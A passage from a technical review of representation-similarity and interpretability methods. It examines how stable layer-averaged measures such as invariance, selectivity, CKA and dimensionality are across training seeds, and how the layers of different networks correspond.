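In this case, training created the agreement. For the fully connected network, the range of ray coverage across optimizers is about 20 times its range across seeds. By the stability criterion, ray coverage can therefore probably reveal the effect of an optimizer, but a firmer conclusion would require several seeds for each optimizer.

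Quiroga and colleagues measured SimpleConv's NV profile at eight points from the start of training to the end to see when it takes shape. The profile stayed mostly fixed after the first one or two epochs (passes through the training data). NV changed only slightly in the early convolutional layers. It changed more, and mostly fell, in the last convolutional layers and the fully connected layers.

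The paper's descriptions of this result seem to conflict. It states that the profile after the first epochs is different from the profile at initialization, but also that the distribution of invariance before and after training is "quite similar". Both could be true if the first statement describes the later layers, which change, and the second describes the early layers, which barely do. Alternatively, the second statement may refer to agreement between runs. Untrained networks resemble one another, and so do trained networks, but the two groups have different profiles. The paper's next sentence, about networks converging to a similar representation despite their random starting weights, favors this second interpretation.

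If the NV of the early layers hardly changes during training, two trained networks may have similar values there mainly because they have the same architecture and receive the same images. The later layers provide better evidence that separate runs learn a similar degree of invariance.

### Selectivity, dimension and other measures

Class selectivity is another score that researchers average over layers. For a unit with a mean activation of μ_max on its favorite class and μ_rest on all other classes, the selectivity index is

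(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 3 on its favorite class and 1 on the rest scores 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained image classifiers with an extra term that rewarded or penalized selectivity, using 20 seeds for each setting. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR10, they reduced mean selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while losing about 2% accuracy. They averaged selectivity within each layer before averaging across layers so that the deeper layers, which have more units, would not dominate.

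Differences this large are easy to distinguish from seed noise, but the training was designed to produce them. The results are less useful for judging how far an individual run differs from the mean, because the error bars are 95% confidence intervals, which show how precisely the mean is known. With 20 runs, each interval extends a little under half the standard deviation between runs on either side of the mean, so individual runs can fall well outside it.

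Selectivity takes longer to settle than the NV profile, which settles after an epoch or two. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity during ImageNet training in ResNet-50, a larger classifier whose layers form four successive modules. Average selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. In the first three, it then fell quickly over three to five epochs and slowly approached a stable level, while in the last it stayed high. Two runs compared during this period could differ simply because one was slightly ahead.

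The timing of changes in layer averages can depend on the seed. *Less is More* (2025) tracks the mean local dimension of a language model's activations, roughly the number of directions in which they vary around a typical point. Some of its experiments study *grokking*, in which a model suddenly begins to generalize long after it has learned its training examples. The onset depended strongly on the seed, but in each run the mean dimension fell as accuracy on new examples rose. If one run has begun to generalize and another has not, their averages will differ even though both go through the same change. It may therefore be better to compare runs at equal accuracy than after an equal number of steps.

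Published layer profiles of large language models rarely include repeated training runs. In *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, Kim (2026) measured the dimensionality of layers in 58 models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. This is the smallest number of principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) needed to reconstruct a layer's activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. It describes the layer as a whole rather than averaging unit scores. In 76% of the models, the middle third of the layers needed a larger share of the available dimensions than the outer thirds.

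This shape seems to come from training. Kim found that a randomly initialized copy of Qwen2.5-3B needed about 91% of the dimensions on average and had no bulge in the middle. Kim also measured Qwen3-8B on five collections of English text and one of Chinese. The layer profiles correlated with one another at 0.94 or higher, although the Chinese text raised the whole profile by about 0.06. In a separate test, Kim found that fine-tuning changed the unevenness of the profile by no more than 10%. But the text comparison used a single model, and a fine-tuned model inherits its base model's weights, so neither result shows what would happen if someone trained the base model again from a new seed.

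The unevenness of the profile also depends on the stage of training. Kim followed 21 training runs through their saved checkpoints. The unevenness grew at first in 20 of them, and in ten it later fell by more than 10% from its peak. The largest fall was 60%.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) provide the closest language-model counterpart to the NV profile. Among other things, they measure how well each layer's representation of a text withstands small changes, such as swapped characters. They compared layer profiles for Pythia-410M, Mamba-370M and BERT-base, which have different designs. Their quality measures changed markedly in the middle layers of Pythia and Mamba but were steadier across the layers of BERT. Because they compared only one model of each design, how much these profiles vary with the random seed is unknown.

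The ten Pythia-410M runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied could be used to measure how closely layer averages repeat across training runs, at least for that model. The researchers tested how well simple classifiers could recover linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the activations, and found similar results across seeds. But they combined all the layers with learned weights before classifying, so they did not test whether individual layer averages repeat.

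### How position and width shift an average

A layer's average also depends on where the layer is in the network and how many units it has. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) calculated a score for each of more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, far more than human judges could have rated.

Their *machine interpretability score* estimates how easily a person could tell what a unit responds to. For each unit, they select example images that activate it strongly and others that activate it weakly. They then take one more image of each kind and use a program that models human judgments of visual similarity to work out which is which. If Δ₊ and Δ₋ measure how much more the strongly and weakly activating images resemble the strong examples than the weak ones, the probability of a correct answer is

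p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)),

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1 and α is a constant fitted to human results. The score is the average of p over 20 such tasks, and guessing would give 0.5. Across units that people had also rated, the machine and human scores had a correlation of 0.80.

The average score for a whole model ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. Within models, the score started high, fell over the first fifth of the layers, rose steadily, and dropped again in the last tenth. Comparing an early layer of one network with a middle layer of another could therefore show a difference that comes only from the layers' positions.

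Wider layers also tended to have higher scores. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between relative width and average score was 0.94, but Zimmermann and colleagues calculated it from five group averages, which hide most of the variation between individual layers. They caution that width may be correlated with other factors, such as depth. In Leavitt and Morcos' networks, for example, the deeper layers have more units.

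Linear layers scored slightly higher than convolutional layers, which scored higher than two common kinds of normalization layer. Zimmermann and colleagues note that these differences are small and are statistically significant because they collected so many scores. In the Anderson–Darling test, a large number of units can likewise make a small, unimportant difference significant.

In one ResNet-50 tracked over 100 epochs of training, the average score was well above 0.5 before training, jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, and then slowly declined. The last normalization layer in each block accounted for most of the jump, so even neighboring layers can change by very different amounts.

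These results don't measure the spread between seeds, because the 835 models differ in architecture and training data and the training curve comes from a single run. They do show that a comparison needs to match layers by position, in networks that share an architecture and have trained for equally long. The effects of position, width and layer type should then largely cancel.

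## Whether the same layer does the same job in two models

Comparing two layer profiles assumes that layer 3 does the same job in both networks. But one network might do in layer 3 what the other does in layer 4.

Corresponding layers of two models are usually more alike than other pairs of layers, especially in small image classifiers. The match is looser in language models, where at least one well-studied function appears in different neighboring layers depending on the random seed.

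### Comparing how two layers arrange the same inputs

Researchers can compare two layers by which inputs each one responds to similarly, instead of comparing their units. For example, a layer may respond almost identically to two photographs of cats and very differently to a photograph of a truck. A layer in another network may group the three photographs the same way using entirely different units.

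*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares layers on this basis. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues applied it to image classifiers in *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020). They gave each network 1,000 test images and recorded a layer's list of activations for each image. They calculated the distance between the lists for each of the 499,500 pairs of images, then correlated these distances with those from a layer of another network and squared the correlation. The method doesn't require pairing units, so the two layers can have different numbers of them.

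CKA follows the same idea but uses similarities instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. Take the table of a layer's activations, with one row for each input and one column for each unit, and subtract each column's mean. For inputs i and j, multiply the two activations of each unit and add up the products over all units. The result, Kᵢⱼ, is large and positive if the two inputs push the same units above or below their usual level. If Lᵢⱼ is the same quantity for the other network's layer, linear CKA is

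CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs.

A small example has three images and two layers with one unit each. With the means subtracted, the first unit's activations are 1, 1 and −2, and the second's are 2, −1 and −1.

| Pair of images | K | L | K × L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with itself | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 with itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 with itself | 4 | 1 | 4 |
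| 1 and 2 (counts twice) | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 and 3 (counts twice) | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 (counts twice) | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The products add up to 9, and the squares add up to 36 for each layer, so CKA is 9/36 = 0.25. The score is low because the first layer groups images 1 and 2 together, while the second groups images 2 and 3.

Reordering the units leaves CKA unchanged, because Kᵢⱼ is a sum over units. Rotating the layer or multiplying all of its activations by one constant also leaves CKA unchanged, but rescaling a single unit changes it. In the two-unit network A, multiplying unit 1's activations by ten and adjusting its outgoing weight leaves the output the same, but CKA between the old layer and the new one is 0.96 instead of 1. The average of the units' NVs stays the same when a single unit is rescaled but changes when the layer is rotated.

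Kornblith and colleagues chose a score that ignores rotations of a layer's units but not every linear mixing of them. An older family of scores, based on *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), finds weighted sums of units in one layer that correlate strongly with weighted sums in the other. Plain CCA gives the same result after any reversible linear mixing of a layer's units. Kornblith and colleagues proved that no score with this property can distinguish layers that have at least as many independent units as there are inputs. With that many units, some weighted sum can reproduce any pattern over the inputs, so every pair of layers gets the same score.

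For ten models with 12 layers each, comparing every layer with every layer of every other model takes 45 × 144 = 6,480 CKA scores. Layer averages require only 120 values, since each is computed from one model alone. However, CKA can show which layer of another network best matches a given layer, which layer averages can't do because two layers with an NV of 0.4 may have nothing else in common.

### Finding a layer's counterpart

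Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to test whether layers correspond. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another and counted the match as correct if both layers had the same position. Matches were correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA and between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time with the CCA-based scores. Guessing would be correct about 10% of the time.

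This test of the scores assumed that the layers correspond, but it also provides evidence that they do. CKA uses no information about a layer's position, so it could hardly succeed so often unless the layers of separate networks shared something that changes with depth. The failure of the CCA-based scores does not count against the correspondence in the same way, because a poor score can miss a real similarity.

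Some of the similarity between the layers may come from the architecture. In a convolutional network, units in deeper layers draw on larger patches of the image, regardless of what the network has learned. Training also contributes. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 had similar early layers, and that both were much less similar to untrained networks.

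They also found cases where a layer's number is a less useful guide to what the layer does. When they repeated the layers of their network to make it eight times deeper, more than half of the network closely resembled its last layer, and a simple classifier trained on each layer's activations stopped improving less than halfway through. Comparing a neighboring layer instead would make little difference in that part of the network. In ResNets, activations recorded after each block's output has been added to its input resembled one another, but activations inside the blocks did not. A researcher comparing two ResNets therefore has to record both at the same point within a block.

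#### From BERT to GPT-2

Early work on language models gave conflicting answers. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) compared BERT models that differed only in their pretraining seed, averaging the results over five pairs. The seed appeared to matter more than the layer when they measured distance with projection-weighted CCA, a variant of CCA that gives more weight to the important directions. Layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own model.

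CKA gave a different result for the same models, with layer 7 closer to its counterpart in the other model than to layers 4 and 10 in its own. A third score, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, is the distance that remains after rotating one layer to fit the other as closely as possible. It could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart. BERT's layers therefore seem to correspond roughly, but these results do not rule out a shift of a layer or two.

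In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) repeated the matching test on five separately trained copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, comparing the residual stream after each layer. Linear CKA matched layers correctly in 69% of cases for GPT-2 small and 61% for GPT-2 medium, well below its near-perfect result for the small image classifier.

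Leask and colleagues' own method did better. It goes through a body of text and builds a dictionary of activations for each layer, adding an activation whenever those already in the dictionary cannot reconstruct it well. Each entry has a label recording the text and word fragment it came from. To compare two layers, they divide the number of labels that appear in both dictionaries by the number that appear in either. Two dictionaries of 1,000 entries with 700 in common would score 700/1,300, or 0.54. Because the labels refer to the text and not to the units, the method can compare any two models that read the same text.

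This score found the right layer in 88% of cases for GPT-2 small and 89% for GPT-2 medium, so much of CKA's shortfall comes from CKA itself rather than from a lack of correspondence between layers. Neighboring layers are alike because each transformer layer only adds to the residual stream, yet the test counts choosing a neighboring layer as a complete failure.

#### Matching layers by their sensitivity

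*Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) matches layers by how they respond to small changes in the input. This is closer to measuring invariance than CKA is. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani choose a set of directions in which to alter an image slightly and calculate how far the layer's activations move, averaged over many images. The result is a square table, G, which describes the layer's sensitivity to every combination of those directions.

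Their score compares two such tables on a logarithmic scale and runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 if the two layers' responses are identical and 0.5 if one layer's squared response is twice the other's in every direction.

The test used small convolutional networks with eight layers to choose from. The best version of the score identified 93.8% of the layers correctly, almost as many as linear CKA. Removing the overall strength of the response and keeping only its distribution over directions lowered accuracy to 78.1%. So part of what identifies a layer is how strongly it reacts to small changes, which could depend on depth and architecture as much as on what the network has learned.

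| Networks | Layers to choose from | Linear CKA | Best CCA-based score | Newer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, Kornblith and colleagues | about 10 | 99.3% | 15.1% | – |
| GPT-2 small, Leask and colleagues | 12 | 69% | 50% | 88% |
| GPT-2 medium, Leask and colleagues | 24 | 61% | 44% | 89% |
| Image classifiers, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani | 8 | 94.4% | 12.5% | 93.8% |

### Similar depths in different language models

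Language models from different companies also have layers that correspond, at least roughly. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 2,048 texts from the web and recorded the activations at the end of every layer for the last token of each text. For each text in each layer, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar activations. Their similarity score for two layers is the average fraction of these ten texts that the layers have in common.

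For one text, about training for ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten nearest neighbors. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six. But layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. The two models seem to go through a similar sequence of arrangements of the texts, and no single arrangement persists throughout.

Across all pairs of models, layers at similar relative depths were more alike than layers at different depths. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so a test that treated every pair of layers as independent would exaggerate the evidence. Wolfram and Schein therefore shuffled the table of scores in blocks of five by five layers, which preserved these local similarities but destroyed the overall pattern. The p-value was below 0.005 for every pair of models.

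Corresponding layers are not always at the same relative depth in two models. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and Mistral-7B has 32. Their early layers matched almost one to one, but then many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few layers of the smaller one. The last layers were all fairly alike, so their exact pairing was unclear. Pairing the layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of each model's depth would be a reasonable first guess for models of different sizes, but it could be off by several layers.

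The match also depends on the input texts. Wolfram and Schein found that Gemma-2-9B and a version trained to follow instructions had similar activations at every depth on web text. On prompts containing instructions, the later layers differed much more. They also gave one model English texts and the other German translations, and the layers still corresponded, but only weakly. A researcher who checks the correspondence on one kind of text and then measures layer averages on another could miss a mismatch.

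### Agreement between seeds falls with depth

A matching test shows that the corresponding layer is the best candidate in the other network, but not how similar the two layers are. Mehrer and colleagues measured that similarity for ten training runs of All-CNN-C, the design on which Kornblith and colleagues had based their network. The runs differed only in their random starting weights, and their accuracies ranged from 84.4% to 85.9%.

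In the first layer, the distances between images were almost the same in every run. Agreement fell steadily with depth. In the final layer, the distances in one run explained only 44% of the variance of those in another, a correlation of about 0.66. Training on entirely different images from the same ten categories reduced agreement about as much as changing the starting weights did.

Other networks showed the same trend to different degrees. In a second small classifier, the shared variance fell to 71%. In AlexNet, which Mehrer and colleagues trained on ImageNet, it was lowest in the first fully connected layer, at 62%, and was 84% in the last layer before the output.

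In the later layers, neighboring layers of one network were more alike than the same layer in two networks. This is consistent with the near-perfect matching by CKA, because the matching test compares a layer only with the layers of another run. Layer 8 of one run passes if it resembles layer 8 of the other run more than it resembles any other layer of that run, even if it resembles layer 7 of its own run more.

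Mehrer and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to the arrangement of images within each category. When they averaged the activations for each of the ten categories and compared only the distances between these averages, the shared variance in the final layer rose from 44% to 88%. Random groups of images gave lower agreement on average, so averaging alone does not explain the improvement. The runs had learned much the same relations between categories such as cats, dogs and trucks, but differed in which individual cats they represented as similar. Training rewards a classifier for separating the categories but leaves the arrangement within each one largely unconstrained.

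Low agreement of this kind need not affect layer averages, because two layers can arrange cat images differently and still have the same average NV. The NV profiles of the 30 SimpleConv runs by Quiroga and colleagues matched closely in the late layers too, so a layer probably reaches a similar degree of invariance in each run, even if it arranges individual images differently.

### How much of a similarity score is chance

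Two unrelated layers usually have a CKA above zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the CKA expected by chance grows with the number of units and falls with the number of inputs.

Suppose each layer has d independent units with equal variance, and a researcher records them on n inputs. A unit in one layer will correlate slightly with a unit in the other by accident, and the squared correlation is 1/(n − 1) on average. There are d² such pairs, so the accidental correlations add up. Dividing by the terms that normalize CKA gives a chance level of about

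d / (n + d).

For 768 units, the width of BERT's layers, the chance level of CKA is 0.43 with 1,000 inputs and 0.07 with 10,000. Real units correlate with one another, so the layer behaves as if it had fewer units, which lowers the chance level. Still, a CKA of 0.5 can mean very different things in wide and narrow layers.

Searching for the best match adds to the problem. Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models produce 144 scores, while an 80-layer model and a 32-layer model produce 2,560. The highest chance score tends to rise with the number of scores, so deeper models can look more similar even if they are unrelated.

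Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassign the inputs of one model, so that its activations for one text line up with the other model's activations for a different text, and recalculate the score. After 200 shuffles, they take the level that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, τ, and convert the original score s to

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.27. If the study reports the highest score over all pairs of layers, each shuffle is applied to every layer of the model and the highest score is taken again.

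The correction weakens the CKA evidence that language and vision models become more alike as they grow more capable. Before the correction, the CKA between the two kinds of model had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45. For scores based on shared nearest neighbors, the correlation was about 0.85 both before and after. The models increasingly place the same inputs close together, but there is little evidence that the distances between inputs match.

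Shared neighbors are less affected because their chance level, k/(n − 1) for k neighbors, does not depend on the layer's width. In Wolfram and Schein's comparison it is 10/2,047, or about 0.5%, so agreement on six or seven neighbors out of ten is far above chance.

The correction matters less for comparing seeds. All copies of GPT-2 small have equally wide layers and read the same text, so the chance level is similar for every pair of layers and should not favor the wrong one. Scoring above the chance level set by shuffling is also not enough to show that two layers do the same job. Two networks that receive the same images will score above chance partly because some images have similar pixels. The two layers must also be more similar to each other than to layers at other depths, as in the matching test.

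A high CKA can also hide a real difference. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so Ding and colleagues deleted the directions with the least variation from BERT's last layer and compared the result with the original. They used the CKA difference between two seeds as a benchmark. The difference caused by the deletions exceeded this benchmark only after they had removed 97% of the directions, leaving about 23 of 768. By then, a simple classifier that used the layer to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. CKA is therefore more useful for finding a layer's counterpart than for showing that the two layers hold the same information.

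### A function that changes layers

The clearest evidence against a fixed correspondence between layers comes from attention heads, the components that let a language model use earlier tokens. Some, called previous-token heads, attend mostly to the token just before the current one. Trott looked for these heads in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds at each size. He ran the models on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each.

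If A(i, j) is the share of attention that a head gives to token j when it processes token i, the head's score for a sentence of n tokens is

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1).

A head that gives 90%, 60% and 90% of its attention to the previous token in a four-token sentence scores 0.8. Trott averaged these scores over sentences and repeated the measurement at 16 points during training.

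The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The curves of each model's highest head score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size. The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others.

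This finding covers only one simple function, attending to the previous token. Trott measured where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the model's predictions. A different version of the score, which compared attention to the previous token with attention to the current one, gave the same results for timing but not for position. Still, the models had the same architecture and training data, so a function's layer can depend on the seed even when those match.

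#### The effect on layer averages

A shift like this can make two nearly identical models look different. Suppose each layer has four heads, and one previous-token head in the whole model scores 0.9 while all other heads score 0.1.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in layer 3 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Heads in layer 4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Average of layer 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
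| Average of layer 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average of both layers | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The head that attends to the previous token is in a different layer in run B than in run A. A researcher who changed the training method between the runs might wrongly conclude that the change had cut attention to the previous token in layer 3 by two thirds.

More runs would reveal the problem but not remove it. If the head formed in layer 3 in five of nine runs and in layer 4 in the other four, the layer 3 average would have a mean of 0.21 across runs and a standard deviation of 0.105. No run would be close to the mean. With nine runs for each training method, the standard error of the difference between the methods would still be about 0.05.

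A shift affects the comparison less when the profile changes gradually. If the layer average changes by g from one layer to the next and one run is δ layers behind another, their averages at the same layer differ by about g × δ. A one-layer shift would produce a difference of 0.02 where the profile rises by 0.02 per layer, and 0.3 where it drops by 0.3.

Repeated runs can therefore also test whether layers correspond. If NV drops by 0.3 between two layers but its standard deviation across runs is only 0.02 there, the runs can typically differ in depth by no more than 0.02/0.3, or about 0.07 of a layer. By this reasoning, the low spread in the 30 SimpleConv runs is good evidence that invariance develops at the same depth in each run of that network, at least where NV changes steeply between layers.

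When a function moves to a different layer, averaging over neighboring layers removes much of the effect, as the last row of the table shows, but it also makes it harder to tell where in the network a difference lies. One can also use CKA or shared neighbors to find each layer's best counterpart, and then compare the averages of the matched layers. The matching should not use the layer averages themselves, because sliding one profile along another until they fit would produce agreement by selection, much as reporting the highest of many CKA scores does.

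### Comparing models without pairing their layers

It might seem simpler to compare every layer with every other layer and average the results. Participants in a short research sprint in 2022 tried this with a score based on information theory. For two layers x and y, let H(x) and H(y) be the amount of information in each, in bits, and let MI be the amount they share. The score for the pair is

MI / (H(x) + H(y) − MI),

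which is 1 if each layer's activations determine the other's and 0 if they share nothing. The similarity of two networks is the average of this score over all pairs of layers.

The participants noticed that a network does not get the highest possible score when compared with itself. To see how serious this can be, suppose network X has three layers. The first holds all five bits of its input, the second keeps three of them and the third keeps one of those three. In network Y, all three layers hold the same three bits as X's second layer. When one layer's information is contained in the other's, the score for the pair is the smaller number of bits divided by the larger.

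| | X, layer 1 | X, layer 2 | X, layer 3 | Average of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, layer 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| X, layer 2 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| X, layer 3 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Each layer of Y | 0.60 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The similarity of X to itself is the average of the first three rows, 0.59, while its similarity to Y is 0.64. X scores as less similar to itself than to Y because its layers differ from one another, which lowers the average. Using CKA instead of the information score would not solve this, since different layers of a network rarely have a CKA of 1 with one another.

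The information score has another weakness. Kornblith and colleagues point out that if every layer of a network can be reversed, every layer contains all the information in the input. Every pair of layers would then score 1, however differently they arranged that information.

Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, combine the layers within each network before comparing the networks, which avoids penalizing a network for having varied layers. They convert each layer's table of similarities between inputs into a table of probabilities of jumping from one input to another, with jumps to similar inputs more likely. Multiplying the probability tables of several layers gives the probability of getting from one input to another in one jump per layer. They then calculate CKA between the two networks' combined tables, which gives a score of 1 when a network is compared with itself.

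The method was tested on networks that differed only in their random seed, with ten runs of each design, giving 45 pairs per design. A useful score should be lower for pairs whose accuracies are further apart. The table shows how well each score ranked the pairs by difference in accuracy, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Model | CKA | Combined layers |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.06 | 0.43 |
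| SmolLM2 (language model) | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| ResNet18 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| ResNet101 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| VGG11 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| VGG19 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

Combining layers helped with the language models and the VGG networks but not with the ResNets. Each number comes from only ten runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. In the language models, layers spread throughout the network tracked accuracy best, while the deepest layers best tracked differences in the models' individual outputs. A researcher with a new model would not know in advance which layers to combine. Combining too many makes the result uninformative, because after enough jumps every starting point leads to the same probabilities.

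None of the 24 older scores in the same benchmark did well on every kind of network either. Even CKA, which is very good at finding corresponding layers in small image classifiers, gave almost no indication of which BERT or VGG11 runs differed in accuracy.

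## What a layer average hides

Two layers can have the same average even though their units behave very differently. Take three layers with 100 activations each, where every score is an NV and 0 means fully invariant:

| Layer | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 activations at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Split | 50 at 0 and 50 at 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Outliers | 95 at 0.2 and 5 at 6.2 | 0.5 | 1.31 |

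Only the split layer has specialized units. Half of its activations do not change when an image is transformed. Transforming an image changes the other half as much as switching to another image does. Some of that other half could also be dead, because Quiroga and colleagues give dead activations an NV of 1.

In the layer with outliers, the average describes none of the 100 activations well. Most are more invariant than the average, and five are far less invariant. If the values for those five rose from 6.2 to 12.2, the average would rise to 0.8, and the layer would seem much less invariant even though the other 95 activations had not changed.

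### Stable averages and informative averages

A layer average has to be stable, but it also has to change when networks learn something different. A measure that gave every activation a score of 0.5 would have a perfectly stable layer average but would be useless because it could not detect such differences.

Training on transformed images lowers NV in the later layers, so NV reflects some differences in training. But if the architecture, dataset and transformation largely determine NV's profile across the layers, as Quiroga and colleagues suggest, NV will rarely identify a run that learned something unusual from the same data.

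In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with four runs of a small language model, which has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. The runs differ in their starting weights and data order. The researchers note a tension between finding the same structure in every run and detecting meaningful differences between seeds.

For each token in its context, every head gets a score called a susceptibility. It is measured by perturbing the head's weights and checking whether the changes that harm the model overall also make that token less likely. If they do, the susceptibility is negative and the head supports the prediction. If the harmful changes make the token more likely, the susceptibility is positive and the head suppresses the token.

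Each token therefore has 16 susceptibilities. In one run, Wang and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in these susceptibilities across 260,000 tokens. The first component accounted for 95.2% of the variance and ordered the tokens by their average susceptibility over all heads. The second accounted for only 2.6%, but it reflected the *induction circuit*, a group of heads that continue repeated text, for example by predicting "cat" after "the cat … the". A structure that seems to count consecutive spaces appeared only from the fourth component onward, and the fourth accounted for 0.3% of the variance.

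An average over all 16 heads would therefore preserve most of the variance but lose most of the evidence for the induction circuit. Averaging each layer separately would probably keep some of that evidence, because the second component had mostly positive weights in the first layer and mostly negative weights in the second. This example is only an analogy for layer averages of NV, since Wang and colleagues kept the scores for different tokens separate. But it does show that the share of variance is a poor guide to what matters in a network.

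When they drew maps of the tokens based on these scores, the four runs looked strikingly alike. Yet different heads did the same jobs (numbering starts at 0):

| Run | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Current-token head (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 3 |

A layer average would correctly be unaffected by changes in the induction heads' indices, but it would change with the number of induction heads. Suppose that induction heads score 0.9 on some measure of induction and all other heads score 0.1. The second layer would average 0.3 in runs 1 and 4 and 0.2 in runs 2 and 3. The average alone could not show whether the layer does more induction in runs 1 and 4 or divides the same work between two heads.

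### Similar scores from different clusters

*Probing clustering in neural network representations* (Nguyen and Kornblith, 2023) gives a direct example of similar layer profiles that hide differences. Nguyen and Kornblith trained image classifiers on 13 broad categories, such as birds and furniture. Each category contained four subclasses that the training labels did not distinguish. They then used an algorithm to cluster the test images within each category by similarity of activations, at many layers in each of three training runs.

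They used two scores. *Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) measures how much an image's cluster reveals about its true subclass. The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) compares the clusters from two runs by checking whether they put the same pairs of images together. Both scores have the form

(observed − expected by chance) / (maximum − expected by chance),

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A small example with four owls (O1 to O4) and four ducks (D1 to D4) shows how the scores can diverge:

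| | First cluster | Second cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | O1, O2, O3, D1 | O4, D2, D3, D4 |
| Run B | O2, O3, O4, D4 | O1, D1, D2, D3 |

Each run misplaces one owl and one duck, so both have the same AMI with the subclasses, 0.08. The ARI between the runs depends on how many pairs of images both runs put together. Each run puts together 12 of the 28 pairs, so by chance 12 × 12/28 ≈ 5.14 pairs would be together in both. The actual number is 4, so the ARI is (4 − 5.14)/(12 − 5.14) ≈ −0.17. The runs recover the subclasses equally well but agree with each other slightly less than expected by chance.

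Nguyen and Kornblith found the same pattern in VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The three runs had very similar AMI profiles, but the ARI between runs was low at most layers. They plot both scores without printing the values, but they do print a simpler score, purity, which is the share of images that belong to the most common subclass in their cluster. Near the end of VGG-16, purity was 0.37, compared with 0.25 if all the images were put in one cluster. The same architecture classified the broad categories with 86.3% accuracy.

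The clusters therefore matched the subclasses only weakly, so clusters from different runs could differ widely from each other, which would be impossible if they all matched the subclasses perfectly. When Nguyen and Kornblith reassigned the subclasses at random, so that each category mixed unrelated things, AMI rose and the runs agreed closely in the last few layers. Networks seem to form the same groups when the groups are visually distinct.

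The clustering algorithm has no random element, so it did not create the disagreement by itself. Still, small changes in the activations can move many images between clusters, so ARI may exaggerate how differently the runs arrange the images. AMI also scores a whole layer rather than averaging over units, but a layer average has the same limitation. It can show that two layers are equally invariant without showing that they are invariant to the same things.

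### Equally accurate runs that work differently

Accuracy often doesn't reveal such differences. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports an average test accuracy of 94.42% for one training recipe, with some seeds above 95%. To find out whether those seeds were really better, the study split the test set in half. After long training, a seed's accuracy on one half hardly predicted its accuracy on the other, so the seeds were about equally accurate on new data of the same kind.

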